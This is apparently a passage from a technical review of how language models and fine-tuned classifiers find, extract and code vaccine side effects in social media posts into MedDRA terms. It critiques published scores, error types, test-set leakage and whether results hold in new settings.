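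Researchers have compared these methods with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Reddit posts about shingles vaccines. Carefully written chain-of-thought prompts worked for finding relevant posts. GPT-4 caught more borderline cases when given examples, but also raised more false alarms. Smaller fine-tuned models did better than either GPT model. The prompted models were still useful for finding reactions that human annotators had overlooked, and they could serve as classifiers where there are too few labelled posts for fine-tuning.

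Adding examples to the prompt made little difference when researchers used language models to judge attitudes to vaccines in general. An example may help most when it settles a question the instruction leaves open, such as whether "half my office was off sick" counts as a side effect report.

Prompts also need testing on posts that were not used to develop them. In *Assessment of the Cultural Nuances in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a study of Facebook posts in Texas, researchers rewrote their instructions to GPT-4 several times until its labels agreed better with human ones. This is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but a score on the same posts would overstate how well the prompt works on new ones, because it was adjusted to fit the posts being scored.

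### Combining several models

An ensemble combines the answers of several models. Caron made one by dividing the training posts into five parts and training five copies of a model, each on a different set of four parts. The copies make somewhat different mistakes, so combining their answers can cancel out some of those mistakes.

If three models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Voting doesn't correct mistakes that all three models make, such as misclassifying the same slang.

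Li, Viswaroopan and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of ensembles for extracting vaccine side effects, in *Improving Entity Recognition Using Ensembles of Deep Learning*. They compared prompted models, fine-tuned language models and two older kinds of network on VAERS reports, Reddit posts and the tweets that Lian, Du and Tang had collected. The older networks were a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words, and BioBERT, a fairly small language model trained on biomedical text. The researchers' ensemble took a majority vote among these two networks and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

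| Model | Adverse events, strict F1 | Adverse events, relaxed F1 | All phrases, strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.269 | 0.400 | 0.258 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.270 | 0.417 | 0.263 |
| Llama 2 13b, fine-tuned | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.716 |
| Recurrent network | 0.763 | 0.871 | 0.805 |
| BioBERT | 0.786 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
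| Ensemble | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.903 |

"All phrases" includes vaccine names and doses, on which the ensemble's strict scores were 0.878 and 0.930.

Fine-tuning more than doubled GPT-3.5's score for adverse events, but two much smaller models scored even higher. Prompted models may have done worse than fine-tuned ones partly because they weren't given the annotation rules. Annotators left out adjectives such as "mild" and ignored relatives' illnesses, but the prompts printed in the paper are single sentences that ask for all the names of vaccines or adverse events and mention neither rule. A fine-tuned model can learn such conventions from thousands of examples.

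The ensemble's strict F1 for adverse events, 0.925, looks too high. The ensemble accepts a phrase only if at least two of its three models vote for it. If each model's recall is about the same as its strict F1 and their mistakes are unrelated, 82% of the phrases would get at least two votes. Even with no false positives, the ensemble's F1 would then be 0.90.

The paper's error counts also suggest that the strict F1 for adverse events is lower than published. Annotators marked 811 adverse events and the ensemble marked 792. In 37 cases the ensemble found the event but got the boundaries wrong. Those cases pass relaxed matching and fail strict matching, so the strict score should be about 0.046 below the relaxed one, but the published difference is 0.009. Calculating strict F1 directly from the error counts gives 0.87 to 0.89 for adverse events and 0.87 to 0.90 for vaccine names. The vaccine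 range agrees with the published 0.878. The ensemble probably does beat BioBERT at marking exact phrases, but by less than the table suggests.

It is also unclear how well any of these models performs on Reddit posts, because the published scores pool all three sources and 92% of the texts were tweets. The paper reports 621 VAERS reports, 9,133 tweets and 131 Reddit posts. A later study that reuses the same data split lists 230 VAERS reports, 3,383 tweets and 49 Reddit posts. The paper's counts are about 2.7 times as high for every source, so they may include each text more than once. If the smaller numbers are right, a random tenth of the data would contain about five Reddit posts, too few for a separate score.

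### Linking a symptom to the right dose

A side effect may be more common after one dose than another, but people monitoring vaccine safety can detect this only if the system links each symptom to a dose. Li, Viswaroopan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Relation Extraction for COVID-19 Vaccine Shot-Adverse Event Associations*, labelled 771 such links in VAERS reports, tweets and Reddit posts. Mentions of sore arms fell from 83 after the first dose to 65 after the second, while mentions of more general symptoms rose, from 26 to 56 for fatigue and from 15 to 39 for headache.

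The researchers gave each model the text with the doses and adverse events already marked, so it only had to link them. They used 647 links for training, 65 for validation and 59 for testing. The numbers of links in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Correct links (of 59) | False links | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
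| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 33 | 81 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 24 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| The same, with a nearest-event rule | 59 | 13 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The same, with a same-sentence rule | 59 | 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The paper's headline result, the 0.97 in the last row, seems to be due mostly to the same-sentence rule, which joins every dose to every adverse event in the same sentence. On its own, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 missed 35 of the 59 links, and the rule recovered all 35. The rule might do just as well without the model, but Li and colleagues don't report that result.

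The rule works on simple sentences such as "second dose gave me a headache". It fails on the invented post about Moderna, where it would link "arm is dead" to "First dose" and miss the second dose, which is in another sentence. The nearest-event rule links each dose to the closest adverse event, so it would link "arm is dead" to both doses. A recall of 1.00 implies that none of the 59 test links crossed a sentence boundary. Longer posts surely contain such links, and a test without them can't show how a system would handle them.

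With only 59 links, chance could also have affected the score. The system was right in 59 of 63 cases, counting the four false links. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 0.85 to 0.98, which corresponds to an F1 between 0.92 and 0.99. The true interval is probably wider, because several links can come from one post and are likely to be right or wrong together. Agreement between the two annotators on these links was also only 0.6.

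A program has to find the phrases that describe adverse events and doses before it can link them. According to the error counts in the extraction study, the ensemble marked about 86% of adverse events and 92% of doses exactly. If those errors are unrelated, it would mark both phrases exactly for about 79% of the links, so even perfect linking could not recover the rest.

### Published tests lag behind current models

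As of December 2026, no study appears to have scored language models released that year on posts about vaccine side effects. Published studies that prompt models to find vaccine side effects mainly use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

Research on related subjects is only slightly more up to date. Wang and colleagues published a study of Reddit posts about drug use in May 2026, but the language models they tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, which scored 0.72 and 0.79. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the main advantage of such models was better recall. That is encouraging for vaccines, where posts are also rare and full of slang, although the task in that study was to recognise a subject, not a personal experience. The paper also warns that running commercial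 models on large collections may be too expensive. *AskGLP1* (2026), a system for exploring patients' accounts of a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines, cites GPT-6 Luna, so at least some researchers in this field have started to look at newer models.

GPT-4's strict F1 of 0.27 therefore does not indicate how well a current model can do. With a good prompt, a current model would very probably score much higher, especially on jokes, slang and sentences about two doses, where the difficulty is in understanding the text.

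It's harder to say whether a current model would beat a small fine-tuned one. On the shingles posts, there is little room to improve on 0.95. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the annotators' habits, which a prompted model can't infer, however capable it is. In one comparison on social media posts about COVID-19 vaccination, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini outperformed the larger GPT-4o at identifying whether people had been vaccinated or planned to be. Putting the full annotation guideline in the prompt might close much of that gap.

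Klein, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) say in *Overview of the 10th Social Media Mining for Health* that the competition's datasets remain available on request and that its scoring sites are still open. A team could therefore fairly easily run a 2026 model on the shingles test posts and compare it directly with the 2025 entries.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up the results and conclude that linking is nearly solved, classification is close behind and extraction needs more work:

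| Texts | Task | Size of test set | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 tweets, 2022 study | Classify tweets | About 1,120 tweets | 0.926 |
| COVID-19 tweets, 2022 study | Extract adverse events | About 680 tweets | 0.770 |
| VAERS, Twitter and Reddit, 2024 study | Extract adverse events (strict) | 811 phrases | 0.925 |
| VAERS, Twitter and Reddit, 2025 study | Link adverse events to doses | 59 links | 0.97 |
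| Reddit posts on shingles vaccines, 2025 | Classify posts | 8,113 posts | 0.951 |

But the tasks require different things. A classifier that answers yes to the post about Moderna is scored as correct, even if it has misread which dose caused the problem or what the problem was. The extraction model has to pick the right words out of sixteen, and the linking model is given those words already marked.

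Prevalence also changes how easy it is to get a high F1. A program that flags every post has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, p, so its score is:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A program that labelled every post positive would score an F1 of 0.75 on the tweets from 2022, 60% of which contained a personal account. It would score 0.63 on the shingles training posts, 46% of which were positive. *BIT@UA at #SMM4H 2024 Tasks 1 and 5* (Afonso, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used 18,185 training tweets about medicines, of which 1,239 (7%) contained an adverse event, and the program would score 0.13 on those. A model with an F1 of 0.75 would therefore be no better than this program on the 2022 tweets, but far better on the tweets about medicines.

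A model that scores well on a collection rich in side effects can also score much worse where they are rarer. Judging by its precision and recall, Nwesri and colleagues' model wrongly flagged about 7.6% of posts without a reaction, assuming reactions were as common in the test posts as in the training posts. If it kept that rate on a collection like the cleaned tweets of Khademi Habibabadi and colleagues, where 1.45% mentioned a reaction, its precision would drop from 0.92 to 0.16 and its F1 from 0.945 to 0.27. The real drop might be smaller if news and arguments are easier to reject.

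Even two scores for extracting adverse events, such as the 0.770 and the 0.925, aren't directly comparable. Both studies used tweets from the same collection, but the later one added other sources, divided the data differently and had its own labelling rules. The later study's comparisons between models are more trustworthy because it tested every model on the same phrases. BioBERT scored 0.786 and prompted GPT-4 scored 0.270 on the same test set, so differences in prevalence or matching can't explain the gap.

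### Test posts in the training data

A model's score is too high if its training data included the test posts. This is a particular worry with social media, because the posts were public long before researchers labelled them. Sehgal and colleagues note that the Reddit posts they studied are available through two public archives, Pushshift and Arctic Shift. Companies train large language models on huge collections of internet text, so their training data may well include some of the shingles posts.

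A model trained on posts that contain "my poor arm is dead" a few times may predict the phrase more easily, but the posts alone don't show that an annotator counted those words as an adverse event. Training on the labels would be much worse, because the model could then repeat the answers without interpreting the posts. The SMM4H organisers keep their test labels hidden, which makes this less likely. The WEB-RADR labels are public but come with tweet IDs instead of text, so a model would need to have been trained on both the labels and the tweets, and to have linked them.

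Fine-tuned models can have the same problem. Nwesri and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa-Large that had been trained on tweets written between January 2018 and December 2022. The shingles test used Reddit posts, so that training data did not include them. But all the tweets that Lian, Du and Tang collected date from that period, so a test on their collection might include tweets the model was trained on.

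Information can also leak without any copying. If researchers split tweets at random, one person's two tweets about the same sore arm may be divided between the training and test sets. Keeping all of a person's posts in the same set would prevent this. A team can also submit many slightly different systems to an open scoring site and keep the best. Some of the winner's advantage would then be luck on those particular posts, even though the team never saw a label.

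No study appears to have measured how much leakage raises scores on vaccine posts. Researchers could test for it by labeling posts written after a model's training data ended and comparing the model's score on them with its score on older posts. A lower score on the new posts could indicate leakage, but it could also mean that the new posts are harder, for instance because they discuss a different vaccine. Researchers could therefore run the same comparison on a second model trained on neither set. If only the first model did worse on the new posts, leakage would be the more likely cause.

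## Mistakes in reading everyday language and turning it into medical terms

Systems that read vaccine posts make three kinds of mistake. They miss health problems that people describe, they record problems that nobody had, and they give real problems the wrong medical term. Studies of vaccine posts seldom count these mistakes separately, so most of the rates below come from studies of posts about medicines.

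### Events that models miss

Slang is one reason AI misses adverse events. In a post that Guellil and colleagues collected, someone taking the antibiotic ciprofloxacin complains that their "stomach is a cement mixer", a phrase with no word for a symptom. People also write "the runs" for diarrhoea or say they are "dragging" when they mean tired. A dictionary method misses these phrases unless they are on its list, and a fine-tuned model may miss them if they were rare in its training posts.

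The best evidence on whether newer models miss less comes from *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, which concerns drugs, not vaccines. The researchers took 160 tweets containing words such as "smack" and "blues", half of them about opioids, and replaced those words with the names of Pokémon characters to imitate slang that no model had seen. With the original words, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each classified at least 90% of the tweets correctly. With the invented slang, they missed an average of about four in ten opioid tweets (recall 0.587), but nearly everything they flagged was right (precision 0.981). The US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of slang terms did far worse, with a recall of 0.10.

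The same study tested the models on 4,062 tweets not selected by keyword, 114 of them about opioids. The four models found between 69% and 97% of the 114, while six word lists found between 5% and 39%. GPT-4 found 87% and GPT-5 about 75%, judging by its published scores, so the newer model seems to have missed more. But the researchers labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged and only a sample of those it had rejected, which overstates the share GPT-4 found. The study shows that language models miss far fewer relevant tweets than word lists do, but not whether each new model misses fewer than the last. All four models are now more than a year old.

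Unfamiliar slang may cause more trouble in extraction and coding than in classification. If a post reads "second dose yesterday and I've been completely" followed by an unknown word, a model could still classify it as a likely report of illness, but it couldn't identify whether the writer had vomited or fainted.

Misspellings such as "dizzyness" cause exact matching to fail in the same way. Language models handle them better because they split unfamiliar words into pieces, some of which appeared in their training data. Spelling correction also helps, but it can turn a slang word into an unrelated ordinary one. For this reason, Douglas (2025), in *Team MonoLink at the ALTA Shared Task 2025*, limited corrections to a single letter after shortening words such as "soooooo".

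Some systems delete emoji before the model reads the post. *BERT-based language model for accurate drug adverse event extraction from social media* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed them from its test tweets on the grounds that they don't help detect adverse events. If someone writes "Booster last night" and adds a vomiting face, deleting the emoji removes the only symptom in the post. Other teams replace each emoji with its name, which keeps the information. There appears to be no count of how many vaccine side effects people report only in emoji.

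People also describe symptoms without naming them, as in the invented post "Couldn't lift the kettle after my flu shot". To read this correctly, a model has to infer a sore or weak arm from what the writer couldn't do. In a real post about a cholesterol medicine, the writer was "not able to remember things like whether I had done something". The medical term for this is "Memory impairment".

The hardest side effects to recover are those described over several posts. Someone might write "Got my booster at noon" and, four hours later, "why is the room spinning". The first post contains no symptom, and a keyword search misses the second because it doesn't mention a vaccine. In *AskGLP1*, 43% of the links between a medicine and a side effect on Reddit came from text that named no medicine. The researchers could usually fill in the name because the posts came from forums devoted to one medicine,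 where the meaning of "my shot" is clear. Vaccine posts on general platforms seldom have that context. *AskGLP1* also gave its model each post without the rest of the discussion, so the model would miss a symptom mentioned only in reply to a question about the person's dose.

### Events that never happened

The invented posts below could each lead a system to record an event that didn't happen after a vaccination.

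| Post | False record | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Two days since my booster and still no fever" | Fever | Negation |
| "Shot tomorrow, I'll probably get a fever" | Fever | Speculation |
| "Flu jab has turned me into a lizard, send crickets" | A skin disorder | Sarcasm |
| "Too scared of clots to book my second dose" | Blood clot | Fear of a side effect |
| "Nurse dies of clots after AstraZeneca jab" | Blood clot, death | News about someone else |
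| "Lost my smell when I had covid, so I got vaccinated" | Loss of smell | The infection |
| "My arthritis pills make me sick, and now I need a flu shot too" | Nausea | Another medicine |

The last two are false because the problem came before the vaccination. Had it come afterwards, it would still count as an adverse event.

The only detailed measurements concern negation and speculation, and they are several years old. *Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media* (Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues, 2022) tested four small language models on 540 tweets about medicines. Of these, 200 reported an adverse event, 73 denied one, 73 speculated about one and 194 did none of these. One denial said that metoprolol, a heart medicine, is "NOT known to cause hypokalemia" (low blood potassium).

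The best of the four models extracted about 61 false events from the 73 denials, or 0.83 per tweet. It extracted 0.63 per speculative tweet and 0.23 per tweet from the 194 ordinary tweets without an adverse event, so speculation was much harder for the model than ordinary tweets. Scaboro and colleagues conclude that the two are about equally hard because they produced similar numbers of false events (46 and 45), but there were more than two and a half times as many ordinary tweets.

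The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to add 478 training tweets that volunteers had rewritten to deny or question an adverse event. For example, volunteers rewrote a tweet about restless legs on quetiapine to include "no #restlesslegs for me". The second was a separate filter that looked for negated or speculative phrases and discarded any event that overlapped one. The table gives results for the best model, averaged over five runs.

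| Remedy | False events in denials | False events in speculation | All false events | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 46.2 | 189.8 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Extra training tweets | 15.4 | 22.0 | 99.0 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Filter | 22.6 | 5.8 | 82.2 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Both | 5.8 | 3.4 | 53.6 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The extra tweets removed almost half of the false events and lowered recall only slightly. The filter removed slightly more false events but also lost about a quarter of the true events that the model had found. One likely reason is that people describe many symptoms with negative words. "I'm not sleeping", "can't lift my arm" and "can't stop shivering" are all real complaints, but a filter that reacts to "not" and "can't" may remove them.

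Scaboro and colleagues argue that missing true mentions does little harm in a large collection, because someone else will report the same problem in words the model can recognize. That is reasonable for a common problem like sleeplessness, but it fails for a serious event that only four people post about, since a model with a recall of 0.52 would find about two of those posts.

Denials and speculation were also far more common in this test than in an ordinary feed. The team searched for words such as "not" and "possible", read about 4,000 matching tweets and kept only 146. Precision would therefore differ in practice.

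Negation has been checked only roughly in vaccine posts. *Monitoring Mentions of COVID-19 Vaccine Side Effects on Japanese and Indonesian Twitter* counted symptoms without checking for negation. The researchers then read samples of 100 tweets for each vaccine and language, and found negation in a minority of those about fever. Denials may be more common after vaccination than with most medicines, because people who expect a fever often say they didn't get one.

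Current models probably handle plain negation much better. *AskGLP1* told GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, to leave out symptoms that people denied, feared or only imagined. Of the side effects the model extracted from Reddit, 88% were correct. The published score doesn't show how many of the remaining 12% were symptoms that people had denied.

Another of its instructions was for the model to ignore any symptom that the writer was unsure came from the medicine, including those marked by "could be", "maybe" or a question mark. This suits a study of side effects that people attribute to a medicine, but it would be dangerous in vaccine monitoring. "Chest pain since my booster, could be nothing" describes an adverse event, whatever the cause. The first people to suffer an unknown side effect can't know that the vaccine caused it, so this rule would remove many of the posts a safety officer most needs.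 A vaccine system should keep symptoms when the writer doubts only their cause, while still ignoring those the writer isn't sure happened.

News and sarcasm also require a program to judge whose experience a post describes and whether the writer means it. When the AstraZeneca clotting story broke, the extraction program in *Monitoring User Opinions and Side Effects on COVID-19 Vaccines in the Twittersphere* correctly picked out "clots" and "thrombosis", but it could not distinguish patients from people discussing the news. There appear to be no measured error rates for sarcasm in vaccine posts.

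### How MedDRA organises symptoms

Once a system has extracted "queasy" from a post, it has to find the matching term in MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators use. MedDRA has five levels. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* uses this word as its example:

| Level | Entry for "queasy" |
|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders |
| High-level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
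| High-level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| Preferred term | Nausea |
| Lowest-level term | Feeling queasy |

A preferred term stands for a single medical concept, and safety databases usually count events at this level. The lowest-level terms beneath it express that concept in different ways. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) divides them into three groups: synonyms ("Joint inflammation" for "Arthritis"), changes in word order ("Tongue biopsy" for "Biopsy tongue") and terms that MedDRA treats as equivalent although their meanings differ slightly. "Bilateral otitis externa", an infection of both outer ears, belongs under "Otitis externa", so a count of preferred terms doesn't show that both ears were affected.

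Coding an invented post such as "Moderna has me feeling queasy" in MedDRA takes two steps. The system first matches the writer's words to the lowest-level term "Feeling queasy", which is difficult because MedDRA has more than 80,000 such terms and most were not written for social media. It then looks up the preferred term, "Nausea". This step is automatic because each lowest-level term belongs to one preferred term.

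Choosing the wrong term at MedDRA's lowest level does no harm if it falls under the same preferred term as the right one. Other mistakes can record an emergency that the person never reported. Guellil and colleagues give "Stomach perforation" as the MedDRA term for the stomach that felt like a cement mixer. A perforated stomach usually needs urgent surgery, while the writer seems to describe churning that kept them awake. The instructions for *AskGLP1* include a rule against this sort of error: code what the person reports, and don't turn a symptom into a diagnosis.

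### Three ways to choose a term

Dictionary matching picks the MedDRA term that shares the most words or letters with the writer's phrase. It is fast, and anyone can see why it picked a term. It works for "bad headache" but fails for "not able to remember things", because that phrase shares no words with "Memory impairment".

Embedding similarity compares meanings. A language model converts each phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases people use in similar ways get similar lists. The program does this for every MedDRA term in advance, then picks the term whose list is closest to that of the writer's phrase. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

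similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value near 1 means the two lists point in nearly the same direction. This method can connect phrases that share no words, but it may also rank a closely related term first, such as "Vomiting" when the right term is "Nausea".

In language-model coding, a large model makes the final choice, usually from a shortlist, because reading the entire dictionary for every phrase would be slow and expensive. The system that Douglas built works as follows:

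1. It corrects spelling and keeps the sentences on either side of the phrase.
2. It searches 127,919 wordings, including everyday ones from outside MedDRA, for the closest matches by spelling and by embedding. This gives up to 400 medical concepts.
3. A smaller model, fine-tuned on phrases that people have already coded, scores these candidates and narrows them to at most 300 MedDRA terms.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the phrase, its context, the candidates, some coding rules and a few examples, and returns its ten best choices in order.

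### Two competitions on coding

Douglas's system was joint winner of a 2025 competition held by the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA). According to *Overview of the 2025 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the organisers marked each phrase that described an adverse event in posts from AskaPatient, the medicine review site, so systems only had to choose the MedDRA term. For the final test, the organisers deliberately picked phrases that looked unlike those in the training data or MedDRA. Of the 74 different terms in that test, 53 (72%) never appeared in the training data, compared with 16% in the development test that teams used to check their progress.

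The table shows how often each system's first choice was right.

| System | Development test | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 28.9% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Douglas | 65.5% | 39.8% |
| The other joint winner | 77.2% | 34.9% |
| Best team in development | 79.8% | 18.1% |

The team that led in development fell from 80% to 18% in the final test, and six of the eight teams scored below the simple embedding method, which had not been trained on these posts. Mollá and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had led the systems to recognise terms that were in their training data. The development posts and their labels may also have been in the training data of some of the large language models, whereas the labels for the final test were new.

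The final test was small, and the scores correspond to 33 correct answers out of 83 for Douglas and 27 for embedding similarity, a difference that chance could explain. The embedding method may also have had a slight advantage, because the annotators who chose the correct terms saw suggestions from several programs, including the same embedding model, though they could choose other terms.

Douglas's system ranked the correct term first 40% of the time and in its top five 78% of the time. Many of the alternatives were nearly identical. For one phrase, six of the ten suggestions were ways of saying "urinary retention". The competition marked near-synonyms wrong even when they would not have changed a safety officer's count of preferred terms, so 40% probably understates how useful the system would be. Douglas still considers it too inaccurate to use without human oversight.

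Some of the 4,200 training labels were also wrong. Douglas found "mood swings" coded as pain in the fingers, and weak calves coded as flatulence, and corrected 81 labels by hand.

In the 2024 SMM4H competition, systems had to find adverse events in 11,799 raw tweets about medicines and then give each event a preferred term, according to *Overview of the 9th Social Media Mining for Health Applications* (Xu, Lopez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). About 22% of the 1,232 events in the test did not appear in the data teams had for development.

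| System | F1, all terms | F1, unseen terms |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.536 | 0.494 |
| Organisers' own system | 0.439 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4 choosing from a shortlist | 0.359 | 0.363 |
| Classifier trained on known terms | 0.295 | 0 |

The zero in the last row occurred because the classifier could only choose among the MedDRA terms in its training data. This is a serious flaw in safety monitoring, where the most important event may be one that nobody has coded before. Systems that search the whole dictionary can at least return terms that were not in the training data. GPT-4 did as well on unseen terms as on the rest, and its low overall score probably had more to do with extraction, where that team's F1 was only 0.392.

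The winning team used large language models to write extra training tweets with varied descriptions of side effects, then trained a group of smaller models on the enlarged collection. Its F1 for extraction was 0.521, slightly below its score for coding. Extraction can score lower because an extra word can make an extracted phrase count as wrong without changing its medical term.

*AskGLP1* reports a much better result. An embedding model found the ten closest lowest-level terms for each phrase, GPT-6 Luna chose one or none, and its choice matched the annotators' for 96 of 100 side effects. A newer model probably explains part of the difference from the ALTA result, but the test was also easier. The phrases were a sample of ordinary complaints, the comparison was between preferred terms, and the annotators saw only the ten candidates the model saw. If the right term was missing from those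 ten and both chose "none", the answer counted as correct. In a separate test on people's reasons for taking the medicine, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% when the researchers counted missing terms as errors.

The system also gives only one code to a phrase that names several problems. It would code "sick and dizzy all night" as either nausea or dizziness and miss the other, unless the extraction step had already separated them.

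### How mistakes accumulate

An event reaches the right count only if every step succeeds. Suppose a system extracts 80% of events and gives 80% of those the correct term. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share that arrives correctly coded is:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Of 100 events, the AI misses 20, assigns the wrong medical term to 16 and assigns the right one to 64. Each of the 16 makes the count for the right term too low and the count for the wrong term too high.

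Errors in the two steps are often not independent, since an unusual phrase can cause both to fail. Of the 100 events, 80 would be coded correctly if all the events that the coding step would get wrong were ones that extraction had already missed, but only 60 if the two steps failed on entirely different events. Multiplying the scores gives a reasonable estimate between these limits, but measuring the real figure requires a test that starts with raw posts.

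In *AskGLP1*, the first step kept 69% of the posts that described someone's experience with a medicine, the extraction step found 78% of the side effects in the posts it read, and the coding was right 96% of the time. Multiplying the three gives 0.52, so about half of the side effects would be found and coded correctly. This estimate is rough because the 69% is based on only 59 posts, with a plausible range of 57% to 80%, and covers all experiences with a medicine, including posts about why someone took it. Still, better coding can't raise the total much, because most of the losses come in the earlier steps. Translating posts before the model reads them adds another step that can fail.

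### When mistakes fall on one symptom or one group

Two systems can miss the same number of events but do very different amounts of harm. In an invented example, people report 1,000 events after each of two vaccines. Fainting accounts for 40 of the events after vaccine A and 20 of those after vaccine B. This twofold difference might prompt an investigation.

| What the software misses | Fainting after A | Fainting after B | Ratio of shares |
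|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Half of all events | 20 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 2.0 |
| Half of the fainting after each vaccine | 20 of 980 | 10 of 990 | 2.0 |
| 30 cases of fainting, all after A | 10 of 970 | 20 of 1,000 | 0.5 |

If the software misses half of all events, the ratio stays the same but is less certain because the counts are smaller. Missing half of the fainting cases after each vaccine also leaves the ratio nearly unchanged. In the last row, the software misses only 30 of 2,000 events, yet vaccine B appears to be the one with the fainting problem. This could happen if vaccine A went mainly to teenagers and the software didn't recognize their slang for passing out. If the 30 misses had been random, overall recall would still be 98.5%, but only about one of the missed events would have been a case of fainting.

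False events also do more damage when they are concentrated under one term. A coding program that turned "my arm is dead" into "Death" would make the same mistake every time, so 100 reports of sore arms would be counted as 100 deaths. If 100 errors were instead spread randomly over the 2,265 preferred terms that *AskGLP1* found in its posts, most terms would gain no false events.

There is very little evidence on which groups of writers the software misreads. *I Been Taking Adderall Mixing it With Lean, Hope I Don’t Wake Up Out My Sleep*, a study of tweets by Black Americans about the misuse of stimulant medicines, cites earlier research in which word lists undercounted depression symptoms among Black Facebook users compared with White users. That research used word lists for a different illness and task, so it shows only that a similar gap is plausible for vaccine posts. No study appears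 to have compared error rates on vaccine posts between dialects, or between native speakers and people writing in a second language.

Posts by second-language writers could cause errors that slang does not. A writer might translate an expression literally, choose a word with a slightly different meaning or leave out the "not" in a denial. Large language models were trained on a great deal of such writing, so they may handle it better than a model fine-tuned on a few thousand American tweets, but this is an untested guess.

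Researchers could measure the problem without knowing who wrote each post. They could take posts that a system reads correctly, ask speakers of several dialects and second-language writers to rewrite them in their own words, and compare recall between the groups. If they included enough rewritten posts about each serious symptom, they could also see whether the system misses fainting or chest pain more often than sore arms.

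## Whether test scores hold for other vaccines, medicines, platforms and languages

Most scores so far come from tests on posts that researchers collected and labelled along with their training posts. A safety officer needs a system that works on unlabelled posts, often about a vaccine that didn't exist when researchers trained the system. The closest test of this is external validation, in which researchers run a finished system on posts that other people collected and labelled.

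Few studies test whether scores hold for other vaccines, medicines, platforms or languages. Gattepaille, Hedfors Vidlin and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective Evaluation of Adverse Event Recognition Systems in Twitter*, found no external validation in about 50 earlier studies of systems that look for adverse events in social media. Their own system's F1 score fell by half on independent tweets. Like most of the other evidence, that test concerned medicines, and it used much older models than today's.

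### Why a score may fall

A new setting usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, and each difference calls for its own remedy.

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Products and symptoms | A model trained on flu shots meets its first posts about chest pain | Train on some posts about the new vaccine |
| Vocabulary | People write "jab" where the training posts had "shot" | Train on posts by the new group of users |
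| Post length | The symptom comes at the end of a long Reddit post | Read long posts in overlapping pieces |
| Prevalence | 1 post in 70 is a mention, where half the training posts were | Filter first, or flag only posts the model is surer about |
| Labelling rules | One team counts flu after a flu shot as an adverse event and another doesn't | Relabel the training posts, or put the rules in the prompt |
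| Dates | New slang, new brands or a frightening news story | Test again at regular intervals |

A model can also overfit, which means it learns quirks of its training collection that don't hold elsewhere. Researchers usually check for this by holding back part of the collection as a test set. But the test posts have the same search terms, months and annotators as the training posts, so they share most of the quirks.

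Some of these causes are easy to tell apart. Recall doesn't depend on prevalence, so a fall in recall must have another cause. If the score recovers when people relabel some of the new posts under the old rules, a change in labelling rules probably caused the drop. To avoid that problem, *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* proposes labelling a second collection of hospital notes under the team's existing guidelines, then training on each collection and testing on the other.

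### A system that lost half its score

Gattepaille and colleagues gave their system a harder task than classification. It had to identify the medicine in a tweet, code the health problem in MedDRA and decide whether the tweet presented the problem as an adverse event of that medicine. They scored the codes fairly leniently, accepting any term under the same high-level term as the right one, so "Vomiting" would count as correct when the right code was "Nausea".

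The researchers trained the system on 97,190 tweets from Epidemico, a health data company, and tested it on another 13,732 from the same source. They then tested it on the WEB-RADR tweets, which two other teams had labelled. The table shows how often each step succeeded on true adverse events. The figures for linking cover only events that had passed the earlier steps.

| | Epidemico test tweets | WEB-RADR tweets |
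|---|---|---|
| Filter keeps the tweet | 95% | 64% |
| System recognises the medicine | 88% | 90% |
| System recognises and codes the event | 74% | 46% |
| System links the two | 80% | 63% |
| Overall recall | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Overall precision | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Overall F1 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Only the recognition of medicines held up, partly because the system looked up names in the same standard drug dictionary that supplied the search terms for the WEB-RADR collection.

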